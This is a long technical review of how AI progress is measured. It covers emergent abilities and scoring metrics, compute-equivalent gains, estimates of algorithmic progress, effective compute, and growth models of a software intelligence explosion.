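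*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with up to about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

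A flat stretch can also mislead people into giving up on a method. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that a different design might help. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

If abilities really do appear suddenly, a developer could train a somewhat larger model and find that it can do something dangerous that the previous model showed no sign of.

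### The same answers scored twice

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the sharp rise often comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens and a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the answer counts only when every token is right, the model's expected score is p³⁰.

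| Probability that a token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Probability that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |

Raising per-token accuracy, p, from 90% to 95% adds 17 percentage points to the answer score, p³⁰, and raising it from 95% to 99% adds 53. The answer score is a smooth, order-preserving rescaling of p, but plotting it makes gradual improvement in p look like an ability emerging.

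Researchers can score the same answers in both ways, which makes emergence an unusually clean test of what rescaling can do. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they gave credit only for fully correct answers, the ability to produce four- or five-digit answers appeared suddenly. When they instead counted the token changes needed to correct each answer, the models improved smoothly with size.

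They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed any sign of emergence. Two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the abilities that an earlier researcher had labelled emergent. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point if the model gives the right option the highest probability. Finally, they produced emergence on purpose in image recognition, where they knew of no reported cases. Small networks got steadily better at recognising single handwritten digits as they grew, but their scores rose abruptly with size if they got credit only for recognising every digit in a set.

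Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They warned that scoring by exact match could hide gradual progress, and on six tasks they found that loss was already improving while scores were flat. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, partly because abilities also emerged on multiple-choice tests, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right.

Multiple-choice scoring distorts progress differently, because the score on a single question is 0 until the right option becomes the most probable one, and 1 from then on. Models with different levels of confidence in the right option can therefore get the same score, so this is not an order-preserving rescaling. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proves that a score with such a threshold can jump even if the model's confidence rises only in tiny steps. We can infer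 from the jump when confidence crossed the threshold, but not how fast it was rising.

### How a short test can fake a flat stretch

Even p³⁰ can look flat if the test has too few questions. A model with p = 80% gets about one answer in 800 fully right, so it has an 88% chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test. A model with p = 70% is about 55 times less likely to get an answer fully right and will almost certainly score zero too, so the test would probably show no difference between them. With 10,000 questions, the better model would get about 12 right and the other probably none. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, every GPT-3 model they tested scored above chance, even under the strict scoring.

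*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) proposes sampling answers to a problem until one passes. A model that needs 800 attempts on average has a success rate of 1 in 800, which would look very small on an ordinary test. The method works only when guessing almost never succeeds, so it can't be used on multiple-choice questions.

Multiple-choice tests need many questions to detect a small improvement over guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to 1% of four-option questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is 25.75%, compared with 25% for pure guessing. On 1,000 questions the standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which is too large to detect the difference reliably. The test would need about 13,000 questions to make the difference twice the standard error.

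### A threshold at a loss of 2.2

A stretch where the score really is flat stays flat on every scale. The loss at which it ends also stays the same, because this is a level crossing measured in loss instead of date. The slope of the score changes there from zero to positive, and no smooth rescaling of the score can remove that change, though it can make the later rise look gentle or steep.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) looked for such thresholds in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. Models with the same loss did about equally well, regardless of their size or how much text they were trained on. Loss can therefore support claims that one model matches another trained on the same data, including claims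 about how much compute a better training method saves.

On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then started to improve. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

To check whether the scoring was responsible, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that models gave to the right option on the two exams. That probability started to rise at the same threshold. They then tried the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so a lower score is better. This score was already improving before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options 25% gets a Brier score of 0.75, and until the threshold the models did no better than that. A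 model can improve toward 0.75 just by becoming less confident in its wrong answers, which requires no knowledge of the subject.

The Brier score can therefore rank two models differently when neither knows any answers, so it isn't a rescaling of accuracy. This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that LaMDA's sudden improvements on some multiple-choice tasks became gradual under the Brier score. The score can improve gradually over a long stretch in which models are only guessing.

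Du and colleagues' threshold of 2.2 is not universal, because loss depends on the training text and on how developers divide it into tokens. On the mathematics problems, where guessing scores about zero, a small success rate could also have gone unnoticed. The threshold is useful for forecasting only once someone knows it. Small errors in it matter because, on the loss curve above, a model reaches 2.2 with 10²² operations but would need about 4.4 times as much compute to reach 2.1.

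### When a nearly correct answer is useless

Defenders of emergence can reply that the strict score is often the one that matters. A computer program with one wrong token may not run, and a bank transfer with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger. But one odd word in thirty does little harm to a translation. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric may depend on what people want, and say they don't know whether human judgments have thresholds.

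The reply is right that an ability which needs every part to work can become useful abruptly after a long period of gradual improvement, as non-stop transatlantic flight did in the AI Impacts study. But this concerns the value of finished answers, and it doesn't make p³⁰ a better measure of capability than p. Both sides can also agree on when a model becomes useful, because the date doesn't depend on which score they plot. If a user needs 30-token programs that work half the time, the model must reach p = 97.7% under either score.

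Schaeffer and colleagues describe emergent abilities as both sharp and unpredictable. Sharpness depends on the scale used to measure performance, but we can test unpredictability by making forecasts. Suppose the share of wrong tokens halves with every tenfold increase in compute, from 20% to 10% to 5%, and an answer counts as correct only if all 30 of its tokens are right. A forecaster who has seen only the first two answer scores, 0.1% and 4%, and draws a straight line through them will predict 8% for the third model. One who has seen the error rate halve and expects it to halve again will correctly predict 21%. Per-token accuracy, p, is therefore the better scale for this forecast, even if the user cares only about the share of correct answers, p³⁰.

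### Jumps within a training run

Some jumps remain when researchers measure the probability of a single token. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied small language models from the Pythia family in five sizes, with ten training runs per size, each started from different random values. In one task, the model sees the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and has to continue with 9. The probability of the right token stayed very small for much of the training, then rose abruptly between two saved versions of the model that were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. Rescaling the probability could change how large the rise looks, but not how few steps it took.

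The rise came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. In some runs, the smaller models never learned the task. The rise coincided with a change in the model's *attention patterns*, which determine how much it uses each earlier token. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the new patterns into the previous version of the model, that version recovered most of the ability. Strict scoring of long answers can't explain the rise, because the answer was one token and they measured its probability.

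Chance also affects comparisons between models of different sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models 200 times at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs formed two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss. The share of successful runs generally rose gradually with model size. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so they may see a sudden leap just because one run fell in the failing group and the run at the next size fell in the successful one.

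So neither side of the original dispute was entirely right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases, and that it is still unclear which changes in behaviour reflect real changes in a model's internal mechanisms. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a claim of emergence is stronger if it still holds when the metric, problems and prompt are changed, and if there is evidence of a mechanism. GPT-3's leap in arithmetic fails the metric check. The Pythia models' leap in copying numbers passes it and has a known mechanism, but copying numbers is far simpler than the abilities that matter for takeoff.

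### Forecasting from below the threshold

Predicting task scores remains difficult in practice. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published results and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend.

In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (November 2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues describe a way to forecast scores using models that still score near zero. They make each problem easier by giving the model a hint, such as the first part of a worked solution. As the hint gets longer, even a small model's accuracy rises smoothly, much as it would with more training compute. They fit one formula for accuracy based on both compute and hint length, then use it to predict a larger model's score without a hint.

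Their best test used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict how a model trained with 10²³ would do on GSM8K. In this test, a stronger model that had the solution provided hints by influencing the choice of each token. The large model solved 25.9% of the problems. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of that result, while a standard curve fitted to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the model families and benchmarks they used, hints reduced the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3.

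The method predicted the scores of large models that already existed, not future ones. It also needs several training runs of each size. With mostly one run per size, its average error on GSM8K was 10.2 points instead of 3.3, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that individual runs can be misleading. Still, the result shows that a later rise can sometimes be predicted even when scores on the original test are flat at first.

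Van Adrichem and colleagues also found a case where even the ranking of models depends on the measure used. They compared seven models that solved between 1.7% and 3.0% of a set of very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The models' ranking by average success rate was almost unrelated to their ranking by how often they solved a question at least once in 50 attempts. A model can do well on the first measure by reliably solving a few questions, and on the second by occasionally solving many.

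## Compute-equivalent gains

Compute provides an agreed unit for the size of an improvement, which benchmark scores and losses lack. If a new training method with compute C performs as well as the old method with compute kC, then k is the new method's *compute-equivalent gain*. For example, a gain of 5 means the old method would need five times as much compute to produce an equally good model.

Let N(C) and O(C) be the performance of the new and old methods with compute C, and let k be the compute-equivalent gain, so that N(C) = O(kC). If g is any order-preserving rescaling of performance, then g(N(C)) = g(O(kC)), so k stays the same.

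A compute-equivalent gain is therefore a claim about how much more training compute would produce the same improvement, and it lets researchers compare improvements on tests with unrelated scoring scales.

### Techniques applied after training

In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the measure to compare techniques that developers apply to a model after its main training. They took the scores from the papers that introduced each technique and ran no experiments themselves.

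| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Toolformer: train the model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation |
| Retrieval: let the model look up similar text | over 43 on one text-prediction test; almost none on some others |
| Few-shot prompting: put solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests; about 2 on two other tests |
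| Chain of thought: prompt the model to reason step by step | over 9 on many tests |
| Verification: generate 100 solutions and let a second model choose | over 26 on school mathematics |
| Minerva: train further on carefully cleaned scientific text | over 67 on hard mathematics; about 5 on easier tests |
| InstructGPT: train on human examples and preferences | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many other tests |

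The extra training usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. However, some techniques greatly increase the compute needed to run the model. Verification multiplies the compute needed for each answer by about 200.

Most of the figures are lower bounds. Toolformer, for example, beat GPT-3 on several tests, although OpenAI had used about 20 times as much compute to train GPT-3. If GPT-3 shows what the old method achieves with 20 times the compute, the gain from tools must be more than 20-fold. This argument depends only on which model scored higher, so it also holds if the scores are rescaled. But the two models also differed in design and training data, so tools may not account for all of the improvement.

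Calculating an exact compute-equivalent gain usually requires an assumption about the scale. In one case, a better way of training the verifier raised a mathematics score from 52% to 60%, while a model with about 200 times the compute scored 72% without it. The order of the scores puts the gain between 1 and 200. Davidson and colleagues narrowed it down by assuming that the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. The technique added 8 points and the extra compute added 20, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the log-odds of success rise linearly instead, the gain is 7.3.

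The assumption matters much more when the line extends beyond the data. Minerva's smallest version beat a model with 67 times its compute on a hard mathematics test, which gives the lower bound in the table. Extending the straight line gives a gain of 1,700, or 1.2 million if the model also takes a majority vote among many answers. Davidson and colleagues call some of these extrapolated figures implausibly high.

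### How fast training becomes more efficient

We can also fix a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. This minimum falls as methods improve, and the factor by which it falls each year is the usual measure of *algorithmic progress*. The name is a little misleading because better training data also lowers the minimum. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that most of the progress may come from data.

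The older estimates are now mainly of historical interest. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) put the rate at about 3-fold a year, or a factor of 22,000 from 2012 to 2023.

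Estimates from 2025 and 2026 are mostly higher, and they differ from one another. In December 2025, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the record at several levels of a benchmark index. Its rate of 60-fold per year is a weighted average across those levels. According to Epoch AI, the median level gives a rate of 16-fold.

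The rate at any one capability level does not change when the index is rescaled, because it depends only on which models reached that level and how much compute they used. The average rate across levels can change, because it depends on which levels are included and how they are weighted, and levels that are evenly spaced on one index may be close together on another.

There are also few models at each level. Epoch AI gives the extreme case of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

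Ho and colleagues made a stronger assumption about the scale. They used three families of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much extra compute it takes to gain a point on their index. Models within a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The researchers then used the Llama rate to convert the points that the best models had gained each year without extra compute into an equivalent increase in compute. The result was 6-fold a year, but the individual families gave 4-fold, 5-fold and 20-fold.

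This method works only if a one-point gain on the index takes the same multiple of compute at every level. The Llama models scored well below the best models of 2025, so stretching the upper part of the index would raise the estimate even if the models stayed the same.

Epoch AI's best guess for compute-equivalent gains in 2026, including training after the main run, is about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. *The Closing Window* (2026), which is about governments' ability to restrain advanced AI, gives the range of published estimates as 3-fold to 60-fold. The difference matters for any law that covers only training runs above a certain size. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 100 times as much compute as a group could use without being noticed. That margin would disappear in about four years at 3-fold a year, or in less than fourteen months at 60-fold.

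Efficiency in running a finished model is separate from efficiency in training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. After allowing for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* combined an estimate of this kind with three estimates of training efficiency and got a gain of 2.5-fold a year.

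*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from February 2026, lists the 3-fold figure for running models alongside two figures of 3- to 4-fold for training. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a technique can make training more efficient without making models more efficient to run, or the reverse.

### Gains that grow with compute

A yearly rate suggests that a better method saves everyone the same factor. To see how this can fail, suppose the part of the loss that compute can remove falls as C^(−0.1) with the old method and as C^(−0.12) with the new one. Here C counts multiples of the compute at which the two methods are equally good. The old method matches the new one when

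(kC)^(−0.1) = C^(−0.12), so kC = C^1.2 and k = C^0.2.

The compute-equivalent gain is 4 when C is a thousand and 16 when C is a million. Both figures stay the same when the capability scale changes, but no single number describes the improvement because the gain depends on C.

Even "the gain at a million" units of compute is ambiguous. If the new method uses a million units, the old one needs 16 million to match it, a 16-fold gain. If the old method uses a million, the new one needs 100,000, a 10-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues point out that both definitions are reasonable, so anyone reporting a gain has to specify which method's compute it refers to.

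There was already reason to suspect this in real models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. Epoch AI notes that if training efficiency improved 10-fold a year, DeepSeek-V3's training would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, although the two designs don't look that different.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the idea by training small language models as LSTMs, the standard design before 2017, and as Transformers, which have largely replaced them. As compute C increased, the reducible part of the loss fell as C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and as C^(−0.093) for Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By these exponents, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its compute-equivalent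 gain over the LSTM by about 2.4.

They found no such dependence for several smaller changes, such as a different way of adjusting the model's weights during training. Most of these gave compute-equivalent gains below 2x.

Extending the curves to the training runs of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. On a log scale, 88% of that gain comes from switching to Transformers and from better balancing model size against the amount of training data, and both of these gains vary with compute. For a training run of only 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold. A university laboratory with a small budget may therefore have benefited far less from a decade of research than a company with a huge budget.

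The total for 2023 is very uncertain because the experiments stopped several orders of magnitude short of real training runs. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860.

Other evidence for dependence on compute is weaker. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for changing exponents and concluded that their effect was negligible, but it fitted curves to published results instead of training matched models. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change since late 2022 in how strongly scores on a difficult multiple-choice exam rise with compute. This doesn't contradict the LSTM experiments, since developers had switched to Transformers years earlier, but it suggests that gains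 from more recent changes may depend less on compute.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers another explanation for the LSTM result. Compute was growing rapidly, so researchers may have looked for methods that suited large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

### The choice of reference method

When gains depend on compute, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a Transformer every year with a *mixture of experts*, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. The developer uses the same method each year but exponentially more compute. The measured gain grows by 63% a year if the baseline is an LSTM, but stays at a factor of 2 if it is an ordinary Transformer.

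Both results are correct, and both hold under any rescaling of performance. But a forecaster who sees only the comparison with LSTMs might conclude that researchers are making new discoveries every year. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how analysts could have made this mistake in the historical estimates, by treating the growing advantage of one old invention as a steady flow of new ones.

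The reference also matters when researchers multiply gains together. The gains multiply exactly if each new method is compared with its predecessor at the compute the new method needs to match the next one. Gundlach and colleagues instead removed one component at a time from a modern Transformer. Multiplying those gains by the gain from switching to Transformers predicted a total of 21.7, but a direct comparison with an LSTM gave 7.9. They attribute the difference to modern components depending on one another. Similarly, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so swapping it in would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

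### Different tests and unreachable levels

The gain also depends on what the test measures, as the figures for Toolformer and InstructGPT show. Rescaling cannot cause such differences, because the tests rank the models differently.

A large gain may also mean only that extra compute is of little use on a particular test. Suppose a technique adds 3 points to the scores on two tests. On one, ten times the compute adds 10 points, so the technique is worth a factor of about 2. On the other, ten times the compute adds only 1 point, so the same 3 points are worth a factor of 1,000. (Both figures assume that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute.)

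If the old method's score levels off below the new method's, no amount of compute will match it and k is undefined. This happens with many AI agents. A language model that can only produce text cannot operate a web browser, however much compute its developer uses. Davidson and colleagues therefore did not estimate a gain for several agent programs, and suggested comparing agent programs with each other instead.

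Just short of such a limit, the gain exists but may be extremely large. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* warns that comparisons involving abilities that have only just become possible can yield huge numbers with little meaning. It also argues that the 44-fold figure may greatly understate progress in image recognition, because it leaves out the work that first made AlexNet's level reachable.

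### Effective compute

*Effective compute* combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the method. If a developer uses 10²⁵ operations and a method with a gain of 10 over the methods of 2020, the effective compute is 10²⁶ operations in 2020 terms. Davidson's takeoff model for Open Philanthropy calculates it for the largest training run as

software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

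The product's growth rate is therefore the sum of the three factors' growth rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses the same product and conservatively estimates that it grows about 10-fold a year, which is as much as Epoch AI attributes to software alone.

Davidson's model uses effective compute as its capability scale. A separate assumption converts effective compute to the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Davidson's best guess was that 10³² operations in 2020 terms would be enough for 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ for all of them.

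The claim that effective compute grew tenfold survives any rescaling of performance, because it means the reference method would now need ten times as much compute to match the best system. It doesn't mean the best system is ten times as capable. Between Davidson's two levels, effective compute grows 10,000-fold while the share of tasks grows only fivefold.

Effective compute still has an advantage over most capability scales. It assigns each system the amount of compute the reference method would need to match that system's performance. A better system always gets a higher number, as long as the reference method keeps improving with compute. If one researcher measures performance by loss and another by the reciprocal of loss, they will still assign every system the same number, because they agree about which systems match. The scale also has a true zero and a physical unit.

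However, someone has to choose the reference method. In the example with exponents of 0.1 and 0.12, C units of compute with the new method are worth C^1.2 units with the old one, so tenfold growth measured by the new method is about 16-fold growth measured by the old one. If the gain were the same at every level of compute, changing the reference would only change the unit, like converting feet to metres. When the gain varies with compute, changing the reference stretches some parts of the scale more than others.

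The product formula has the same problem. If a developer keeps using the new method and raises its compute from a thousand units to a million, effective compute in terms of the old method rises 4,000-fold. The extra factor of four looks like better software, although the developer increased only its compute. A model that forecasts software and compute separately and then multiplies them can easily miscount this factor.

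*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* uses an extreme example in which a system with software quality A and training compute T has effective compute of min(A, T) × T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases effective compute from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases, although the usual formula, A × T, would give 100,000. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows how much an estimate based on inputs can differ from what the resulting system can do.

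Effective compute can measure capability or only inputs, depending on how researchers obtain it. If they test a system and find how much compute the reference method needs to match it, they get a capability scale, probably the best one available for comparing training methods. Researchers who model takeoff can't test future systems, so they have to calculate effective compute from budgets, chip prices and an estimated rate of software progress. This gives a measure of inputs and a prediction about capability.

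Even the tested version does not establish how much a given increase matters. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI models with human experts at experimental research, using both a compute multiplier and the quality of their final results. The compute multiplier rose about 85-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, and its growth accelerated. The quality of the results doubled about every 15 months, with no statistically significant change of pace. The data are too noisy to rule out such a change, but faster growth in the compute multiplier does not necessarily mean faster growth in research quality.

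## Mathematical models of an intelligence explosion

If AI systems came to do all the research that improves AI, each improvement would also improve the researchers. Most mathematical models of this feedback loop start from the equation

dA/dt = kA^p,

where A measures how good the AI systems are, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k and p are constants, with k positive. The exponent p expresses how strongly progress feeds back on itself. When A doubles, the speed of progress doubles if p is 1 and quadruples if p is 2. Each doubling of A therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

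| p | Growth of A | Length of each doubling, compared with the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | twice as long |
| 1/2 | quadratic | 1.41 times as long |
| 1 | exponential | equally long |
| 2 | singular | half as long |

If p is 2 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take six months, three months and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. Growth is singular in this way whenever p is above 1. The formula that gives infinite output in the discussion of GDP is the case p = 2.

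Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. The equation could still describe AI progress well until some limit slows that progress, just as an exponential describes the growth of a bacteria colony well until the food runs out.

### How rescaling changes the exponent

Suppose one researcher measures A and another measures B = A^m, where m is positive. By the chain rule, dB/dt = mA^(m−1) · kA^p. Written in terms of B, this is a constant times B to the power

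1 + (p − 1)/m.

If p is 2, the second researcher finds an exponent of 3 when m is 1/2 and 1.1 when m is 10, so the size of the exponent is a matter of convention. But the two researchers agree on whether the exponent is above, below or equal to 1, because m is positive and dividing p − 1 by it doesn't change the sign.

Two descriptions of the same growth may disagree if one measures capability as A and the other as B = log A. If dA/dt = kA^p, then dB/dt = kA^(p−1), which is the constant k when p is 1. Growth that is exponential in A is then linear in B, and the exponent in the growth equation falls from 1 to 0. When p is above 1, the growth rate of B is not a power of B, but B still becomes infinite on the same date as A.

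### Bostrom's doubling and Thorstad's straight line

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as the effort put into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. According to *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a forum post, Bostrom suggests that progress in hardware and software has doubled systems' intelligence every 18 months. If human effort was constant, recalcitrance must have halved whenever intelligence doubled. Bostrom also assumes that an AI system improving itself would supply effort in proportion to its intelligence, I. Together these assumptions give dI/dt = kI², under which intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

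The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper the post summarises, thinks the 18-month figure is inconsistent with history. The summary cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential improvements in hardware produced only linear gains in performance. But exponential growth and linear gains could both describe the same history, because if I doubles every 18 months, its logarithm J rises by the same amount in each 18-month period.

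The choice between I and J matters once AI systems do the research, because growth depends on which one their research effort is proportional to. If effort is proportional to I, growth is singular, meaning that I becomes infinite in a finite time. If effort is proportional to J, then dJ/dt = kJ, so J grows exponentially and I grows doubly exponentially, which is faster than any exponential but never infinite. People have supplied the effort so far, so the historical record would be the same in both cases.

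In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad writes that a singularity hypothesis must first specify which quantity grows, and chooses general intelligence. More recent models avoid quantifying intelligence by using something countable instead.

### Counting research labour

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson ask whether progress would keep accelerating if AI did all AI research while the amount of computer hardware stayed fixed.

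We can derive their condition from a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how technology improves:

dA/dt = δL^λ · A^(1−β).

Here L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's efforts. The exponent β is positive, because people find the easy ideas first.

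Let A be the amount of research labour that AI supplies per unit of compute. If C is the total compute that runs AI researchers, then L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's law gives

dA/dt = δC^λ · A^(1+λ−β).

With C fixed, this is the equation at the beginning of this section, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth accelerates from doubling to doubling if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if

r = λ/β > 1.

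The numbers r and p have the same threshold but are otherwise different, since p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. If both are half as large, r is still 1.5 but p is 1.1. (The literature can be confusing here, because Ord uses the letter r for the exponent p.)

A toy model by Eth and Davidson shows how adding AI researchers can offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The model starts with one AI researcher, and each researcher writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and if that pattern continues, infinitely many fit into eight months. Doublings get faster only if each takes less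 than twice as many papers as the last.

### Why the threshold depends on what A measures

Unlike intelligence, A can be counted. If the same computers used to run 1,000 AI researchers and now run 2,000 equally good ones, A has doubled. A also has a true zero, and amounts of labour can be added together, so the condition r > 1 is a definite claim about the world.

However, it holds only for this A. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) describes r as the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs, when both grow exponentially. Suppose r is 0.7, so that progress fizzles, and we measure B = A² instead of A. B grows twice as fast as A, so the measured r is 1.4. The research hasn't changed, but labour is now proportional to the square root of B, so the threshold is 2 instead of 1. Anyone who estimates r from a benchmark index and compares it with 1 is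 assuming that research labour is proportional to the index.

Ord points out that a model of this A describes an efficiency explosion, not an intelligence explosion. It ends with an enormous number of researchers who are only as good as the first ones. He regards the model as a lower bound because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

Eth and Davidson try to include such improvements by counting a new capability as a doubling of software if it raises AI's cognitive output as much as doubling efficiency would. This is a matching claim, so it doesn't depend on how anyone scores intelligence. But it measures the improvement by its effect on output, and like a compute-equivalent gain, it is undefined if no number of copies of the old system could do the new one's work.

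### Estimates of r

Researchers have estimated r from the past by comparing how fast software became more efficient with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson report Epoch AI's central estimates for five fields:

| Field | r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (efficiency in using data) | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

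They consider the image recognition estimate the most relevant, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate is also based on the compute needed to train a system to a fixed level, whereas A in the model concerns the compute needed to run one.

Eth and Davidson raise their estimate for AI software to between 1 and 4, to allow for techniques applied after training and for new capabilities. The allowance for new capabilities, perhaps a factor of two, is the most sensitive to the choice of capability scale, because nobody has measured how many old systems equal a new one. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made past progress while compute was growing. They put the probability of an explosion under these conditions at 30 to 60%.

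A later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025), uses values from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2, which gives about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at least at first. The forum post *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models that also fall both above and below 1, but warns that the available measures of research input and output are very imperfect.

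Progress could be fast even with r below 1. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling takes a month and that λ is 1. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency rises about thirtyfold in ten months. If r is 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and A would become infinite 82 days from the start.

### The compute bottleneck

The most common objection is that research needs compute for experiments as well as labour. Davidson and Houlden therefore replace L in Jones's law with a combination of the two:

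research input = L^α × (compute for experiments)^(1−α),

up to constants. With fixed compute, the condition becomes r = λα/β > 1. If λ/β is 2 and labour and compute are equally important, so that α is 0.5, r is exactly 1.

This formula is optimistic because it lets researchers make up for any shortage of compute by thinking harder. If every idea needs an experiment of a fixed size, extra labour eventually adds nothing. The speed of progress is then at most proportional to A^(1−β), which has an exponent below 1, so there is no explosion however many researchers the computers can run. According to the summary, Thorstad makes a similar but more general objection that a component that cannot improve quickly limits the whole system.

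Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an experiment needs half as much compute whenever A doubles, the number of experiments grows in proportion to the number of researchers, and the condition is again λ/β > 1. But they admit that experiments on small systems may reveal little about the most advanced ones. They also suggest that past improvements may have been easy to find because each increase in compute opened up new methods to try, which would not happen with fixed hardware.

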